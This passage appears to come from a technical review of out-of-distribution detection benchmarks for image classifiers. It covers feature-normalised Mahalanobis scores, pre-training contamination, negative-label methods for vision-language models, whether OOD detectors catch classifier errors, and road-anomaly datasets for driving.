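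Across 44 ImageNet networks, normalisation lowered the average FPR95 on the OpenOOD sets from 42.5% to 34.9%. With SwinV2-B, FPR95 on NINCO fell from 58.2% to 31.3%. Normalisation worsened detection on only three networks, including two transformers whose feature lengths already varied little.

The Mahalanobis score often fails on blank frames because a plain black image activates few parts of a network, which makes its feature vector short, and the score rates images with short vectors as familiar. On three networks, the original score failed 5, 10 and 14 of NINCO's 17 unit tests. The normalised score, which first rescales all feature vectors to the same length, failed none.

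Later work uses the distances to all the classes. *MahaVar* (2026) observes that an ID image usually lies close to one class and far from the rest, so its distances vary widely, while an OOD image tends to have more even distances. Images with distances of (40, 100, 100) and (40, 50, 60) to three classes are equally close to their nearest class, but the variance is 800 for the first and about 67 for the second. MahaVar adds the variance to the Mahalanobis score and claims the best results on ImageNet under the OpenOOD v1.5 protocol. The weight on the variance needs tuning, which Lee and Kang avoid by subtracting the logarithm of the variance from the logarithm of the nearest distance. Their version beat Mahalanobis++ on 16 of 17 networks.

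### The pre-training problem

Pre-training on more data has improved detection more than normalising features has. Müller and Hein tested several networks in two versions, one trained only on ImageNet-1K and one pre-trained on ImageNet-21K. With Mahalanobis++, pre-training lowered average FPR95 from 44.6% to 24.3% for ConvNeXt-B, from 40.1% to 26.7% for SwinV2-B and from 46.7% to 32.5% for DeiT3-B. Normalising the features of the pre-trained ConvNeXt-B lowered its average FPR95 by about 9 points, less than half the reduction from pre-training.

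"Natural Adversarial Examples", the paper that introduced ImageNet-O, warned that the test would become trivial for models trained on ImageNet-21K, the collection its images come from. The leading models train on that collection anyway. EVA02-L first learned to fill in hidden parts of images, then trained on the ImageNet-21K classes, and finally on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K. It may have learned to label the "unknown" objects in ImageNet-O from the same photographs.

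A comparison with DINOv3-7B gives some idea of how much this matters. That network was pretrained on a very large image collection without labels, and Rozumnyi and colleagues then trained only a final linear layer on ImageNet-1K. The image collection may overlap with the test sets, but the network was not trained on the ImageNet-21K class names. The table shows each network's best FPR95, in per cent.

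| Set | Taken from ImageNet-21K | EVA02-L | DINOv3-7B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-OOD | yes | 18.8 | 38.4 | +19.6 |
| SSB-hard | yes | 33.1 | 51.4 | +18.3 |
| ImageNet-O | yes | 18.0 | 30.6 | +12.6 |
| SSB-easy | yes | 30.0 | 41.8 | +11.8 |
| Species | no | 40.2 | 49.0 | +8.8 |
| OpenImage-O | no | 5.8 | 8.6 | +2.8 |
| NINCO | no | 16.9 | 18.1 | +1.2 |
| Textures | no | 21.2 | 22.4 | +1.2 |
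| iNaturalist plants | no | 1.2 | 1.4 | +0.2 |
| Places | no | 25.3 | 17.8 | −7.5 |

EVA02-L leads by at least 11 points on every set taken from ImageNet-21K and by less than 9 on every other set. One would expect this if models benefit from having learned the OOD classes.

The evidence isn't conclusive, because the two networks differ in many other ways. DINOv2, an older network trained like DINOv3, doesn't fit the pattern, since it trails EVA02-L by about 12 points on both ImageNet-O and NINCO. EVA02-L also does nearly as well on Species, which excludes every species in ImageNet-21K, as on ImageNet-O. It wrongly accepts 15.1% of the 172 images in the cleaned Species sample and 12.3% of the 309 in the cleaned ImageNet-O sample, a difference that could be chance. The error rate on ImageNet-O also shows that the task isn't trivial for such a model.

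Whether training on ImageNet-21K gives a model an unfair advantage on ImageNet-O depends on what the test is for. A monitor that has to flag anything outside a fixed list of classes works better if its network has also been trained on other objects, so it makes sense to use that training. But the model's ImageNet-O score is weak evidence of how it will treat an object missing from all of its training data.

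### A test set made from ImageNet's own mistakes

Every benchmark in this group uses the ImageNet-1K validation images as its normal data, and many of their labels are wrong. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) collected new labels for *Are we done with ImageNet?* and found that recent classifiers had improved much less than the original labels suggested. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 images with seven trained annotators for *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. They judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect, and found that 33.3% of the images show objects from more than one class and 3.8% show none of the 1,000 classes.

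That 3.8% is contamination in the opposite direction, with OOD images counted as ID. Under FPR95, a detector can reject 2,500 of the 50,000 images labeled ID. A perfect detector would reject the 1,886 that are really OOD, and the benchmark would count them as false alarms. The effect on current scores is probably small, because detectors accept most of these OOD images.

Rozumnyi and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Volkov's, turned these errors into a test. They started with 2,597 validation images to which the relabelling had assigned no class, including many marked only as "uncertain". (Volkov and colleagues' final count was 1,886, probably because the relabelling was still under way when the test was started.) Two annotators independently examined each image, along with a description from the language model GPT-5.4, reverse image search results, the original label, and the classes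 that most resembled the picture or that people often confused with its label. If they disagreed, a third annotator joined them, and all three had to agree on a verdict.

They accepted 655 images as OOD, each with a specific name outside the 1,000 classes (522 different names in all). Another 962 showed an ID class, and 980 remained ambiguous. Even trained people find it hard to judge that a picture contains nothing from a list of 1,000 classes. Of the 474 images that the relabelling had marked as showing no ImageNet-1K class, 197 did show one.

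A little over half of the 655 pictures show something closely related to their original label, such as a tayra labelled as a weasel or a diesel locomotive labelled as an electric one. Others are less closely related, such as a cloudy sky labelled "wool". All of the pictures were collected in the same way as the ID images, so a detector is less likely to tell the two sets apart by style.

DINOv3-7B had the best result from 30 classifiers and 21 detectors, an FPR95 of 64.4%. EVA02-L reached 65.0% with Mahalanobis++, only 5.5 points better than with MSP. Pre-training on ImageNet-21K helped less here than on the older sets, by 4.7 points on average over seven pairs of networks.

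The set's small size doesn't explain its difficulty. With 655 images, the 95% margin of error on FPR95 is just under four points, while the gap to the next hardest set tested is almost 17. But the set is too small to rank the top detectors, since the best two for each network differ by at most 2.6 points.

How the images were selected matters more. A human labeller once accepted each picture as a member of an ImageNet class. The set therefore resembles ImageNet-O, except that its images fooled people rather than a ResNet-50, so 65% is not an estimate of how often a detector misses ordinary unknown objects.

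The training set may contain the same mistakes. If people filed tayras under "weasel" in the validation set, they probably did so in the training set too, and a classifier that accepts a tayra as a weasel may have learned that error from its training data. This is a conjecture, because Volkov and colleagues make no claims about the training labels. It can't be the whole explanation, because models that never trained on ImageNet labels also do badly. Other researchers can't check the images yet, because the team plans to release them only after a venue accepts the paper.

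### Vision-language models and lists of wrong answers

Vision-language models such as CLIP learn from images paired with text and place each image close to the words that describe it in a shared space. This lets them classify images using only a list of class names. With the 1,000 ImageNet names and ordinary confidence scores, the best of eight such models had an FPR95 of 71.8% on Fi-ImageNet-1k, worse than EVA02-L.

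A method called NegLabel adds a list of negative labels, which are names of things outside the ID classes. It scores an image by the share of its similarity that goes to the ID names:

$$s(x) = \frac{\sum_{c \in \text{ID}} e^{\cos(x,c)/\tau}}{\sum_{c \in \text{ID}} e^{\cos(x,c)/\tau} + \sum_{m \in \text{neg}} e^{\cos(x,m)/\tau}}, \qquad \tau = 0.01$$

Suppose a photograph of a black-footed cat has a similarity of 0.30 to "lynx", an ID class, and 0.32 to "black-footed cat". If no other name contributes noticeably to the score, it is 1/(1 + e²), or about 0.12, and the detector rejects the image. If the list lacks "black-footed cat" and its closest entry is "sofa" at 0.20, the score is almost exactly 1, and the detector accepts the cat as a lynx. Because τ is small, tiny differences in similarity have a large effect on the score.

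Rozumnyi and colleagues compared several lists. The table shows the average FPR95 (%) on Fi-ImageNet-1k across the eight models, and the FPR95 of the best model, SigLIP2-g.

| Negative labels | Average | SigLIP2-g |
|---|---|---|
| none | 77.8 | 71.8 |
| 5,000 WordNet terms chosen to be far from the ID classes | 74.6 | 68.9 |
| 500 outlier categories from a language model | 70.2 | 64.6 |
| 20 lookalikes for each ID class, from GPT-5.4 | 58.6 | 51.3 |
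| lookalikes and WordNet terms together | 58.8 | 51.2 |
| the 522 true labels of the test images | 13.8 | 6.0 |

The error is about 51% at best with generated labels and 6% with the true labels. Rozumnyi and colleagues conclude that the models already represent the images well enough and that the missing vocabulary is the obstacle.

That claim is slightly too strong. With the true labels, the detector has a short list that contains the correct label for every OOD image and few irrelevant ones. A list broad enough to cover unforeseen objects would also contain many names that resemble ID images, which would lower those images' scores. When Rozumnyi and colleagues kept every lookalike from ten runs of GPT-5.4, about 74 per class, the average error rose to 60.9%. GPT-5.4 also wrote descriptions that helped the annotators name the test images, so its lists may match those names unusually well.

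The best list also depends on which unknown objects turn up, so choosing one means guessing what to expect. The WordNet terms gave an average error of 1.2% on the iNaturalist plants, compared with 40.4% for the lookalikes, but the lookalikes were 16 points better on Fi-ImageNet-1k. These models are also well behind EVA02-L on the older sets. Their lowest average errors with any of the deployable lists were 29.6% on OpenImage-O, 47.6% on ImageNet-O and 40.7% on NINCO.

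### What counts as unfamiliar to a model trained on the web

A model trained on much of the web has probably seen captioned images of tayras, donuts and fur seals. If so, none of the sets above is OOD in the sense of being unlike its training data. They test whether the model can tell that an object is not on a list of 1,000 class names, which is useful but different from detecting unfamiliar data.

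Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue in *OODBench* that defining OOD by category no longer works for such models. The models' developers often keep the training data secret, and the categories in web text are open-ended, so nobody can establish that a class is new. Collecting extremely rare objects doesn't solve the problem, because they may still have been in the training data and may have little to do with practical use.

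Lin and colleagues instead look for familiar objects that a model has probably learned poorly. An object qualifies if it has little connection to the picture's main subject (perhaps a toothbrush at the edge of a street scene) or if it appears in an unusual form (perhaps a crushed bicycle). They reason that captions mostly describe the main subject in its usual form, so models learn less about everything else.

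To find such cases, they used models that score how well an image matches a piece of text. An object that was present but got an unusually low score or rank became a candidate. Candidates went into the hard group if the scoring models agreed, and into the simple group if only one model flagged them. After people had checked the candidates, the benchmark had about 40,000 yes-or-no questions, 18,000 of them hard. Further questions test counting and reasoning about objects. Ten leading vision-language models did notably worse on these images than on ordinary ones, even though the objects were common.

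OODBench's selection of test cases has the same weakness as ImageNet-O's filter. Many vision-language models use image encoders similar to the models used to pick the test cases, so the results show that these failures exist but not how often they occur in ordinary use. Unlike the other benchmarks here, OODBench scores models on correct answers about familiar objects and doesn't test whether they can recognise an input as unfamiliar and decline to answer.

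## Does flagging unfamiliar inputs catch a model's mistakes?

A perfect OOD detector would catch every mistake a classifier makes on objects outside its classes, but none of its mistakes on familiar ones. The number of mistakes it misses therefore depends on the classifier's accuracy and how often unknown objects appear. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that researchers should test runtime monitors, which reject a model's unsafe outputs while it operates, on the model's errors instead of on OOD data.

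### The case for OOD benchmarks

If a photograph shows nothing from the 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes, every label the classifier can give is wrong, so a safe system has to detect such photographs. In *Monitizer*, which presents a tool for building and comparing monitors, Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues (2024) say that a network's answer to an OOD input is unreliable however confident the network is. Their example is a traffic-sign classifier trained on pictures from Nevada and then shown a European sign, or a billboard with an elephant on it. They add that mathematical verification takes too much computation for practical networks and mostly covers inputs close to the training data, so it might show that a network can handle rain but not that it can handle the elephant.

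Monitors built from the training data are often the only check engineers have on a classifier's answers. A vehicle can use a distance sensor to confirm that it will stop before an obstacle, but Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021) point out in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* that usually no sensor or conventional program can confirm that a classifier has named an object correctly.

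OOD labels also make methods easy to compare. Whether a photograph shows a known class doesn't depend on the classifier, so every team can use the same labels. Error labels vary by classifier, because each network gets different images wrong. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) describes how this can distort a test of error detection. A method that retrains the classifier might make it less accurate, and if the extra errors are easy to detect, the method's score goes up.

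Hendrycks and Gimpel tested MSP on both OOD detection and error detection and reported the results separately, so defenders can also argue that nobody had to treat one as a substitute for the other. But Jaeger and colleagues find that most later OOD papers involving a classifier give catching the classifier's failures as their main purpose, yet test only whether a method detects a shift in the data.

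### The inputs a model gets right

Guérin and colleagues start from the scope of a model f, the set of inputs on which its answer f(x) matches the correct answer Ω(x):

$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

A perfect monitor would accept everything in this set and reject everything else. A perfect OOD detector instead accepts everything in the ID set, which depends on the training data and not on how well the model learned from them. The two sets overlap but aren't the same:

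| | Model is right | Model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | detector accepts a right answer | detector accepts an error, which costs safety |
| Unfamiliar input | detector rejects a right answer, which costs availability | detector rejects an error |

In engineering, availability means how ready a system is to deliver correct service. A system with low availability stops or calls for help when it could have continued.

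The loss of availability comes from covariate shift. When Guérin and colleagues brightened the CIFAR-10 test images in steps, a ResNet-34's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then to 55.2% and 37.9%. These figures don't show where the images become OOD. A monitor that rejected every image at the first step would reject about four correct predictions for each error it caught. Full-spectrum evaluation addresses this by crediting detectors for accepting covariate-shifted images.

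Rejecting an image of an unknown class never discards a correct answer, because the model can't be right about it. Guérin and colleagues concede this, and unknown classes are most of what ImageNet-O and OpenImage-O test. They still object to OpenImage-O's labelling, arguing that images that are hard for people aren't necessarily hard for a network. That objection seems irrelevant when a photograph shows no known class, since the network's answer will be wrong however easy the picture was for people to label.

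The errors on familiar inputs remain even when the OOD set contains only unknown classes.

### What a perfect detector would miss

To measure those errors, Guérin and colleagues used three sets of small images as ID data: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a collection of house numbers. They paired each with nine OOD sets. Three contained unknown classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to make a network fail. They ran a DenseNet and a ResNet on all 27 pairs. Because they knew which images were OOD, they could simulate a detector that perfectly separated ID from OOD images and count the errors it would reject.

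In 18 tests on unknown classes, a flawless OOD detector caught a median of less than 93% of the network's errors. It caught an even smaller share on the altered and attacked images.

The 7% depends on the mix of images in the test. Let π be the share of inputs that show unknown classes and e the classifier's error rate on familiar ones. A perfect detector catches all the errors in the first group and none in the second, so the share it catches is

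$$\frac{\pi}{\pi + (1-\pi)\,e}$$

Benchmarks often have similar numbers of in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) images, so OOD images account for a large share of a model's mistakes. In deployment, a camera may rarely capture an unknown object. Suppose a ResNet-50 with 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet classifies 10,000 images, of which 100 show unknown classes. It gets those 100 wrong, along with about 2,356 of the familiar ones, so a perfect OOD detector would catch about 4% of its mistakes. If the classifier were 99% accurate on familiar images, the same detector would catch about half.

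Some of the ResNet-50's apparent errors come from wrong labels in ImageNet. An error count also gives every error the same weight, although confusing two breeds of terrier is harmless in most uses and mistaking an unknown obstacle for a plastic bag may not be. A detector that catches 4% of the errors could therefore still catch the worst ones.

Real detectors do less well than the simulated one. Ferreira and colleagues scored three monitors on 79 datasets, both by whether they recognised OOD images and by whether they blocked wrong answers. If a monitor rejects a familiar image that the classifier has mislabelled, that is a false alarm by the first measure but a success by the second. The researchers concluded that the monitors were no more accurate than one that raised alarms at random.

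A monitor can catch slightly more errors if engineers fit it only to training images that the classifier labels correctly. Monitors usually learn what is normal from all the training images, including the few that the classifier gets wrong. The ResNet-34 mislabelled 127 of its 50,000 training images. Guérin and colleagues left such images out when fitting Outside-the-Box, a monitor that draws a box around the training features of each class and rejects anything outside it. The average share of errors it caught rose from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in how many of its alarms were justified.

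### Testing for errors directly

Jaeger and colleagues ran a larger comparison in which success meant catching wrong answers. They measured success with AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve. Coverage is the share of predictions the system accepts, and risk is the error rate among them. AURC averages the risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better.

For example, suppose a classifier makes five predictions that, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Accepting the top one, two, three, four and five gives error rates of 0%, 0%, 33%, 25% and 40%, an average of 19.7%. If the confidence score had ranked the two wrong answers last, the average would be 13%. If the classifier had also got one of those two right, the average would be 4%. AURC therefore improves with either a better monitor or a better classifier, which removes the incentive to create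 easy errors.

The team used six datasets, including wildlife photographs (iWildCam), tissue images and ImageNet photographs grouped into broader classes (BREEDS). They tested up to twelve scores on convolutional networks and nine on a vision transformer. The test inputs included ordinary images, unknown classes, corrupted images and sub-class shifts, where a known class appears in a new variety, such as an unfamiliar kind of ape.

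Some of the transformer results appear below, as AURC multiplied by 1,000. The Mahalanobis score was then a leading OOD detector.

| Dataset | Kind of test image | MSP | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | ordinary | 86.1 | 188 |
| BREEDS | ordinary | 1.9 | 4.7 |
| BREEDS | new variety of a known class | 105 | 159 |
| CIFAR-100 | corrupted | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | unknown classes from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 219 |
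| CIFAR-100 | unknown classes from TinyImageNet | 255 | 222 |
| iWildCam | unknown animals | 267 | 360 |

The Mahalanobis method does better on the unknown classes added to CIFAR-100 but worse on everything else here, including the unknown animals in iWildCam. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that no method from the literature beats a softmax baseline across a realistic range of failures.

That conclusion needs some care because it rests on two baselines, plain MSP and a version that averages the softmax output over 50 runs with parts of the network randomly switched off. Neither is reliably better, and an engineer would have to choose one beforehand. On shifted tissue images with the transformer, plain MSP did much better, with an AURC of 62.5 against 304, while on unknown animals the averaged version did much better, with 163 against 267.

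Jaeger and colleagues criticise OOD benchmarks, but they still test the detection of unknown classes separately. These tests leave out familiar images that the classifier got wrong, because penalising a detector for missing those errors would obscure how well it handles new classes.

They also found that many published OOD comparisons may understate how well MSP works on transformers. A transformer's top probabilities are often so close to 1 that standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds them to exactly 1, which loses the ranking among those images. Switching to 64-bit numbers raised the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones on BREEDS from 89% to 94%.

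### Good at novelty, no better than chance at errors

The methods in that study date from 2021 or earlier, but newer detectors show the same split. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, ran 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but with different training methods. For each detector they measured how well it separated right from wrong answers on familiar images, and then how well it separated each of those groups from OOD images. The table gives average AUROC in per cent for three detectors:

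| Detector | Right vs wrong answers | Correctly classified ID vs OOD | Misclassified ID vs OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.8 | 90.7 | 67.7 |
| KNN | 63.2 | 89.1 | 84.0 |
| GRAM | 50.0 | 89.7 | 89.7 |

GRAM is as good at recognising unknown inputs whether or not the classifier got the familiar image right. It also contains no information about which familiar images the classifier got wrong, since 50% is chance. (The OOD figures are high partly because they include easy sets, such as handwritten digits and synthetic images.)

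In an OOD benchmark, MSP's 67.7% is a weakness. It means that MSP often ranks a misclassified familiar image below an unknown object. But a system that must avoid acting on wrong answers should reject both. An OOD benchmark treats every familiar image as one to accept, so MSP scores lower for behaviour that would make the system safer.

At the FPR95 threshold, a detector rejects only 5% of in-distribution images. A ResNet-50 misclassifies 23.8% of the ImageNet test images. Even if every rejected image were one of these errors, the detector would catch at most 21% of them (5 out of 23.8) and miss at least 79%. Lowering that minimum requires a stricter threshold or a more accurate classifier, because a better detector would still reject only 5% of the images.

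A more accurate classifier won't necessarily get a better OOD score. Among the 56 networks, average AUROC rose with accuracy up to about 76%, the level of a standard ResNet-50, and then fell slightly. Krumpl and colleagues suspect that newer training methods bring the features of known and unknown images closer together. A team that picked its network by OOD score could choose one that makes more mistakes on familiar images.

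### Detectors that measure something other than novelty

Guérin and colleagues' objection to OOD testing would apply even if detectors were perfect. Li and colleagues argue that detectors built on an ordinary classifier can't be perfect, because they rely on label uncertainty or distance in feature space, and neither is the same as novelty. Training a classifier to tell its classes apart doesn't require it to learn what separates them from everything else.

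Their clearest case is the network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks. It labelled 95% of its test images correctly, but its Mahalanobis score barely beat chance at detecting dogs as unfamiliar (53.7% AUROC). A better distance formula wouldn't have helped much, because the network gave cats and dogs almost the same features.

For ImageNet, Li and colleagues fitted their linear separator to the features of two ResNets and two vision transformers. They call it an oracle because it learns from OOD examples. It still made mistakes on the harder sets, which they treat as irreducible, meaning that no feature-based detector could avoid them.

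"Irreducible" is a little strong for this error, because a non-linear classifier might separate features that a linear one can't. The oracle does show that the features don't contain the information needed to separate them in any simple form.

A second experiment concerned information that the features do contain. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions in feature space that best suited each OOD set, the Mahalanobis score's AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But for one of the transformers, the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist. A developer therefore can't tell which directions to keep without knowing which unfamiliar objects the model will encounter.

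Logit-based detectors go wrong in both directions:

- Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so the model is unsure which label to give although the picture is familiar. Detectors separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%.
- On the "striped" pictures in Textures, models were as confident as on ordinary ImageNet images, and the detectors did no better than chance. (Many of those pictures show zebras, an ImageNet-1K class, so some of that confidence was justified.)

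Over 14 networks and three OOD sets, MSP accepted 66.5% of OOD images on average at the usual threshold.

Larger models reduce the problem slowly. On ImageNet-OOD, MSP accepted 77.4% of OOD images with a ResNet-50 and 56.2% with ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a large transformer pretrained on images from the internet. Even with that model, the oracle's error was above 5%, and the best real detector did clearly worse than the oracle. In a comparison of 54 models, detection improved with accuracy at first, but above about 75% accuracy the pretraining data mattered more. Detection scores were much higher for models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which contains the ImageNet-OOD classes.

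Replacing the classifier with a model that estimates how probable each image is can also fail, as Li and colleagues show with a one-dimensional example. Familiar data follow a normal distribution with mean 0, and unfamiliar data follow one with mean 2, both with variance 1. A model that has learned the familiar distribution exactly gives 2 and −2 the same probability, although 2 is much more likely to be unfamiliar. Its AUROC is about 86%. A badly wrong model whose mean is far below zero treats lower values as more familiar, and it reaches 92%, the best possible. The best detector depends partly on what the unfamiliar data look like, so an exact model of the familiar data isn't enough.

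These are objections to the methods, and Li and colleagues explicitly distinguish them from complaints about benchmark images. If these objections are right, a low score on a clean OOD benchmark accurately reflects a bad detector. Guérin and colleagues object to the benchmark itself, and their objection would hold even for a perfect detector. Testing for error detection instead would answer their objection and weaken the objections to the methods, because uncertainty about the label is a poor sign that an input is unfamiliar but a fairly good sign that the answer may be wrong.

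The argument from principle also doesn't show how badly detectors do in practice. EVA02-L accepts fewer than one in five ImageNet-OOD images at the usual threshold, although its pretraining included those classes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that pretraining on many classes helps, and they recommend it to anyone who has to use a classifier to detect unfamiliar inputs.

### Two monitors instead of one

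One reply to both objections is to use two monitors, one for unknown objects and one for likely errors on familiar ones. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the OpenOOD datasets. The system accepts a prediction only if an OOD score and MSP each pass a separate threshold. The evaluation counts both misclassified familiar images and accepted OOD images as errors.

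The table gives AURC multiplied by 1,000 for DeiT-B on ImageNet and the near-OOD and far-OOD sets.

| OOD score | Alone, near | Alone, far | With MSP, near | With MSP, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 241.4 | 98.2 | – | – |
| Mahalanobis | 252.5 | 99.2 | 226.2 | 77.3 |
| KNN | 261.2 | 102.7 | 229.3 | 79.1 |
| ViM | 299.9 | 139.8 | 231.7 | 81.9 |
| Energy | 355.9 | 214.4 | 240.8 | 97.8 |
| GRAM | 488.2 | 424.8 | 240.9 | 97.4 |

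None of the OOD scores in the table beats MSP alone when the task includes catching ordinary errors. Adding Mahalanobis to MSP lowers AURC by 21% on the far sets but only 6% on the near ones. Adding Energy barely helps, probably because it uses the same logits as MSP. The gain on the near sets may be smaller partly because roughly 42% of the images in SSB-hard show known objects.

The results overstate how well the pairs work, however, because the metric uses the test images to pick the best pair of thresholds at each level of coverage. One option is to set the OOD threshold so low that it rejects nothing, so a pair can't score worse than MSP alone. At the single best setting, measured by F1 (which balances accepting right answers against rejecting everything else), adding Mahalanobis gained at most 0.2 points.

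Li, Sha and colleagues also ran a fairer test on CIFAR-100. They chose thresholds using CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, then switched to MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The F1 score was 24.4% for MSP, 24.9% for ReAct and 26.0% for the two together. The pair would have reached 31.9% with thresholds chosen on the MNIST test itself, so using the wrong thresholds lowered its score by almost six points, far more than the one point or so it gained over ReAct alone. The test covered only one pair of detectors and one change of dataset, but deployed systems always have this problem, because nobody can set their thresholds using objects they haven't yet encountered.

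A second monitor can also lower availability. If each monitor rejects 5% of the model's correct answers, the system loses up to 10% of them unless engineers loosen both thresholds.

Combining the two kinds of information in one score also looks promising. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) try to catch confident errors, which MSP can't flag. They add to MSP a measure of how typical an image's features are for the predicted class. The measure uses a residual much like ViM's. They chose every setting using ID data alone and report that the combined score matched or beat MSP in 382 of 385 tests on shifted images, across five networks. The gains were largest on natural shifts such as ImageNet-A, the companion set to ImageNet-O.

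Distance in feature space seems much less useful for catching errors without that link to confidence. In *ShiftGuard* (2026), a small study of one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, distance-based scores failed to guarantee an error rate below 5% among accepted predictions when the guarantee was based on 250 labelled images. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reviews earlier evaluations and reports that elaborate scores rarely beat softmax baselines at detecting failures.

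### Can an OOD ranking still pick the best monitor?

The other reply is that an inaccurate proxy can still be useful. Developers can keep using OOD benchmarks to choose between detectors if the ones that do best on OOD data are also the best at catching errors.

Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors on both OOD detection and error detection: MSP, energy, ReAct combined with each of those two, Mahalanobis and Outside-the-Box. For each task, they used a statistical test over the 54 combinations of OOD set and network to decide which monitor in each pair was better. The results differed between the two tasks. Outside-the-Box clearly caught the largest share of errors but didn't stand out as much on OOD detection. They also found that the benefit of adding ReAct was clearest in the error tests.

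This is moderate evidence. The 54 combinations mix unknown classes with altered and attacked images, so it isn't clear how much the rankings would differ on unknown classes alone. The monitors also used the thresholds that gave the best F1 score, which a developer wouldn't know in advance.

In tests by Krumpl and colleagues, GRAM had the second-best average rank of 21 detectors on OOD data, while MSP was among the lower ones. But MSP scored 84.8% at separating right answers from wrong ones, and GRAM did no better than chance. A developer who used the OOD ranking to choose a single monitor for all errors could have picked one that was useless on familiar images.

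The ranking of OOD detectors can change with the type of unfamiliar input. Azeem and colleagues compared monitors on a small network for handwritten digits. GradNorm, which uses the network's gradients, had the highest AUROC on images with added noise (89%) but one of the lowest on images with inverted colours (0%).

The evidence therefore supports using separate monitors more than it supports using OOD scores as a general ranking. An OOD benchmark can still help developers choose the monitor for unknown objects, if something else handles errors on familiar ones. In the CIFAR-100 tests by Li, Sha and colleagues, GRAM had the worst AURC of any detector on its own, but combining it with MSP gave the best result on far-OOD images, lowering AURC from 368 to 313. On ImageNet with DeiT-B, the same combination brought almost no improvement. Developers would need to repeat the comparison on their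 own network, because in the study by Krumpl and colleagues the match between network and detector explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than either did alone.

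## Do road-scene benchmarks predict how an automated vehicle behaves?

No published study appears to have measured whether a detector that scores better on a road-anomaly benchmark prevents more collisions. The nearest evidence comes from closed-loop tests, in which the system's own steering and braking change what its sensors record next. Most of these tests evaluate whole driving models or collision-risk monitors, but they give reasons to doubt that scores on recorded images predict behaviour on the road.

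### Why whole-image tests fit driving poorly

An ImageNet-O photograph shows one clear subject, and a detector gives the whole image one score. In a road scene, nearly everything is familiar and the unknown object may be tiny. In SegmentMeIfYouCan's obstacle track, the average obstacle covers 0.10% of the image, according to Chan and colleagues. On a camera image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, that area equals a square about 45 pixels wide. Shrinking the image to 224 pixels across, a common input width for ImageNet networks, would leave the obstacle about five pixels wide. Road benchmarks therefore use segmentation networks, which label every pixel.

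The input is also a video, so it matters when a detector reacts. For example, a vehicle travelling at 90 km/h reaches an obstacle 75 metres ahead in three seconds, and a camera that takes ten pictures a second takes 30 in that time. If detector A flags the obstacle in the first 20 pictures and detector B in the last 20, both have the same detection rate per picture. A vehicle that brakes at 6 m/s² from the first alarm needs 52 metres to stop, so with detector A it stops 23 metres short of the obstacle. Detector B's first alarm comes a second later, when only 50 metres are left, and the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 18 km/h.

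Scoring by pixel instead of by image makes the problem worse, because an obstacle covers more pixels as it gets closer. A pooled pixel score therefore gives most weight to the moments when the vehicle has least time to react. *Detecting What Matters* (2025) points out that distant objects often don't affect a vehicle's immediate actions. That is true in slow traffic, but at 90 km/h an object 75 metres away does affect them.

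Finally, a driving system has to produce a manoeuvre, and an object's unfamiliarity doesn't determine which manoeuvre is right. A plastic bag and a concrete block may be equally unfamiliar to the network, but the vehicle can safely drive over only the bag. An odd sculpture beside the road is just as unfamiliar and requires no reaction.

### How researchers made the road benchmarks

Cityscapes, a set of German street scenes with 19 labelled classes, usually supplies the ID data. Researchers have obtained the unknown objects by putting them on real streets (Lost and Found), pasting them into existing images (Fishyscapes), simulating them (StreetHazards), withholding known classes from training (BDD-Anomaly) and searching for them online (the anomaly track of SegmentMeIfYouCan). The sizes in the table are averages per object, as a share of the image.

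| Test set | Where the unknown objects come from | Extent | Object size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | placed on German streets and filmed | 1,203 frames, 13 scenes, 9 kinds of object | 0.08% |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | frames from Lost and Found with corrected labels | 12 scenes, 7 kinds | 0.13% |
| Fishyscapes Static | pasted into Cityscapes images | – | – |
| StreetHazards | placed in CARLA, a driving simulator | 250 anomalies | – |
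| BDD-Anomaly | motorcycles, bicycles and trains in ordinary US street images | 810 images, 3 kinds | 0.55% |
| RoadAnomaly21 (anomaly track) | photographs from the internet | 100 images, 26 kinds | 4.12% |
| RoadObstacle21 (obstacle track) | placed on roads and photographed | 327 images, 8 scenes, 31 kinds | 0.10% |

Filming a staged object yields many nearly identical frames, so the 1,203 frames of Lost and Found contain far less variety than 1,203 separate scenes would. The set is also contaminated with images of children and bicycles, which it counts as anomalies although networks trained on Cityscapes learn to recognise both. Chan and colleagues removed those images before using the set.

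*AD4AD* (2026) criticises StreetHazards for putting unrealistic objects in places that don't matter for driving. It also considers the three classes withheld in BDD-Anomaly a poor choice of anomaly, since any vehicle on sale would already recognise a motorcycle. Its criticism of both SegmentMeIfYouCan sets is that every image contains an anomaly, which leaves out the anomaly-free scenes that make up most driving. It prefers AnoVox, a simulated benchmark that has several kinds of sensor data and places objects where they would affect the vehicle.

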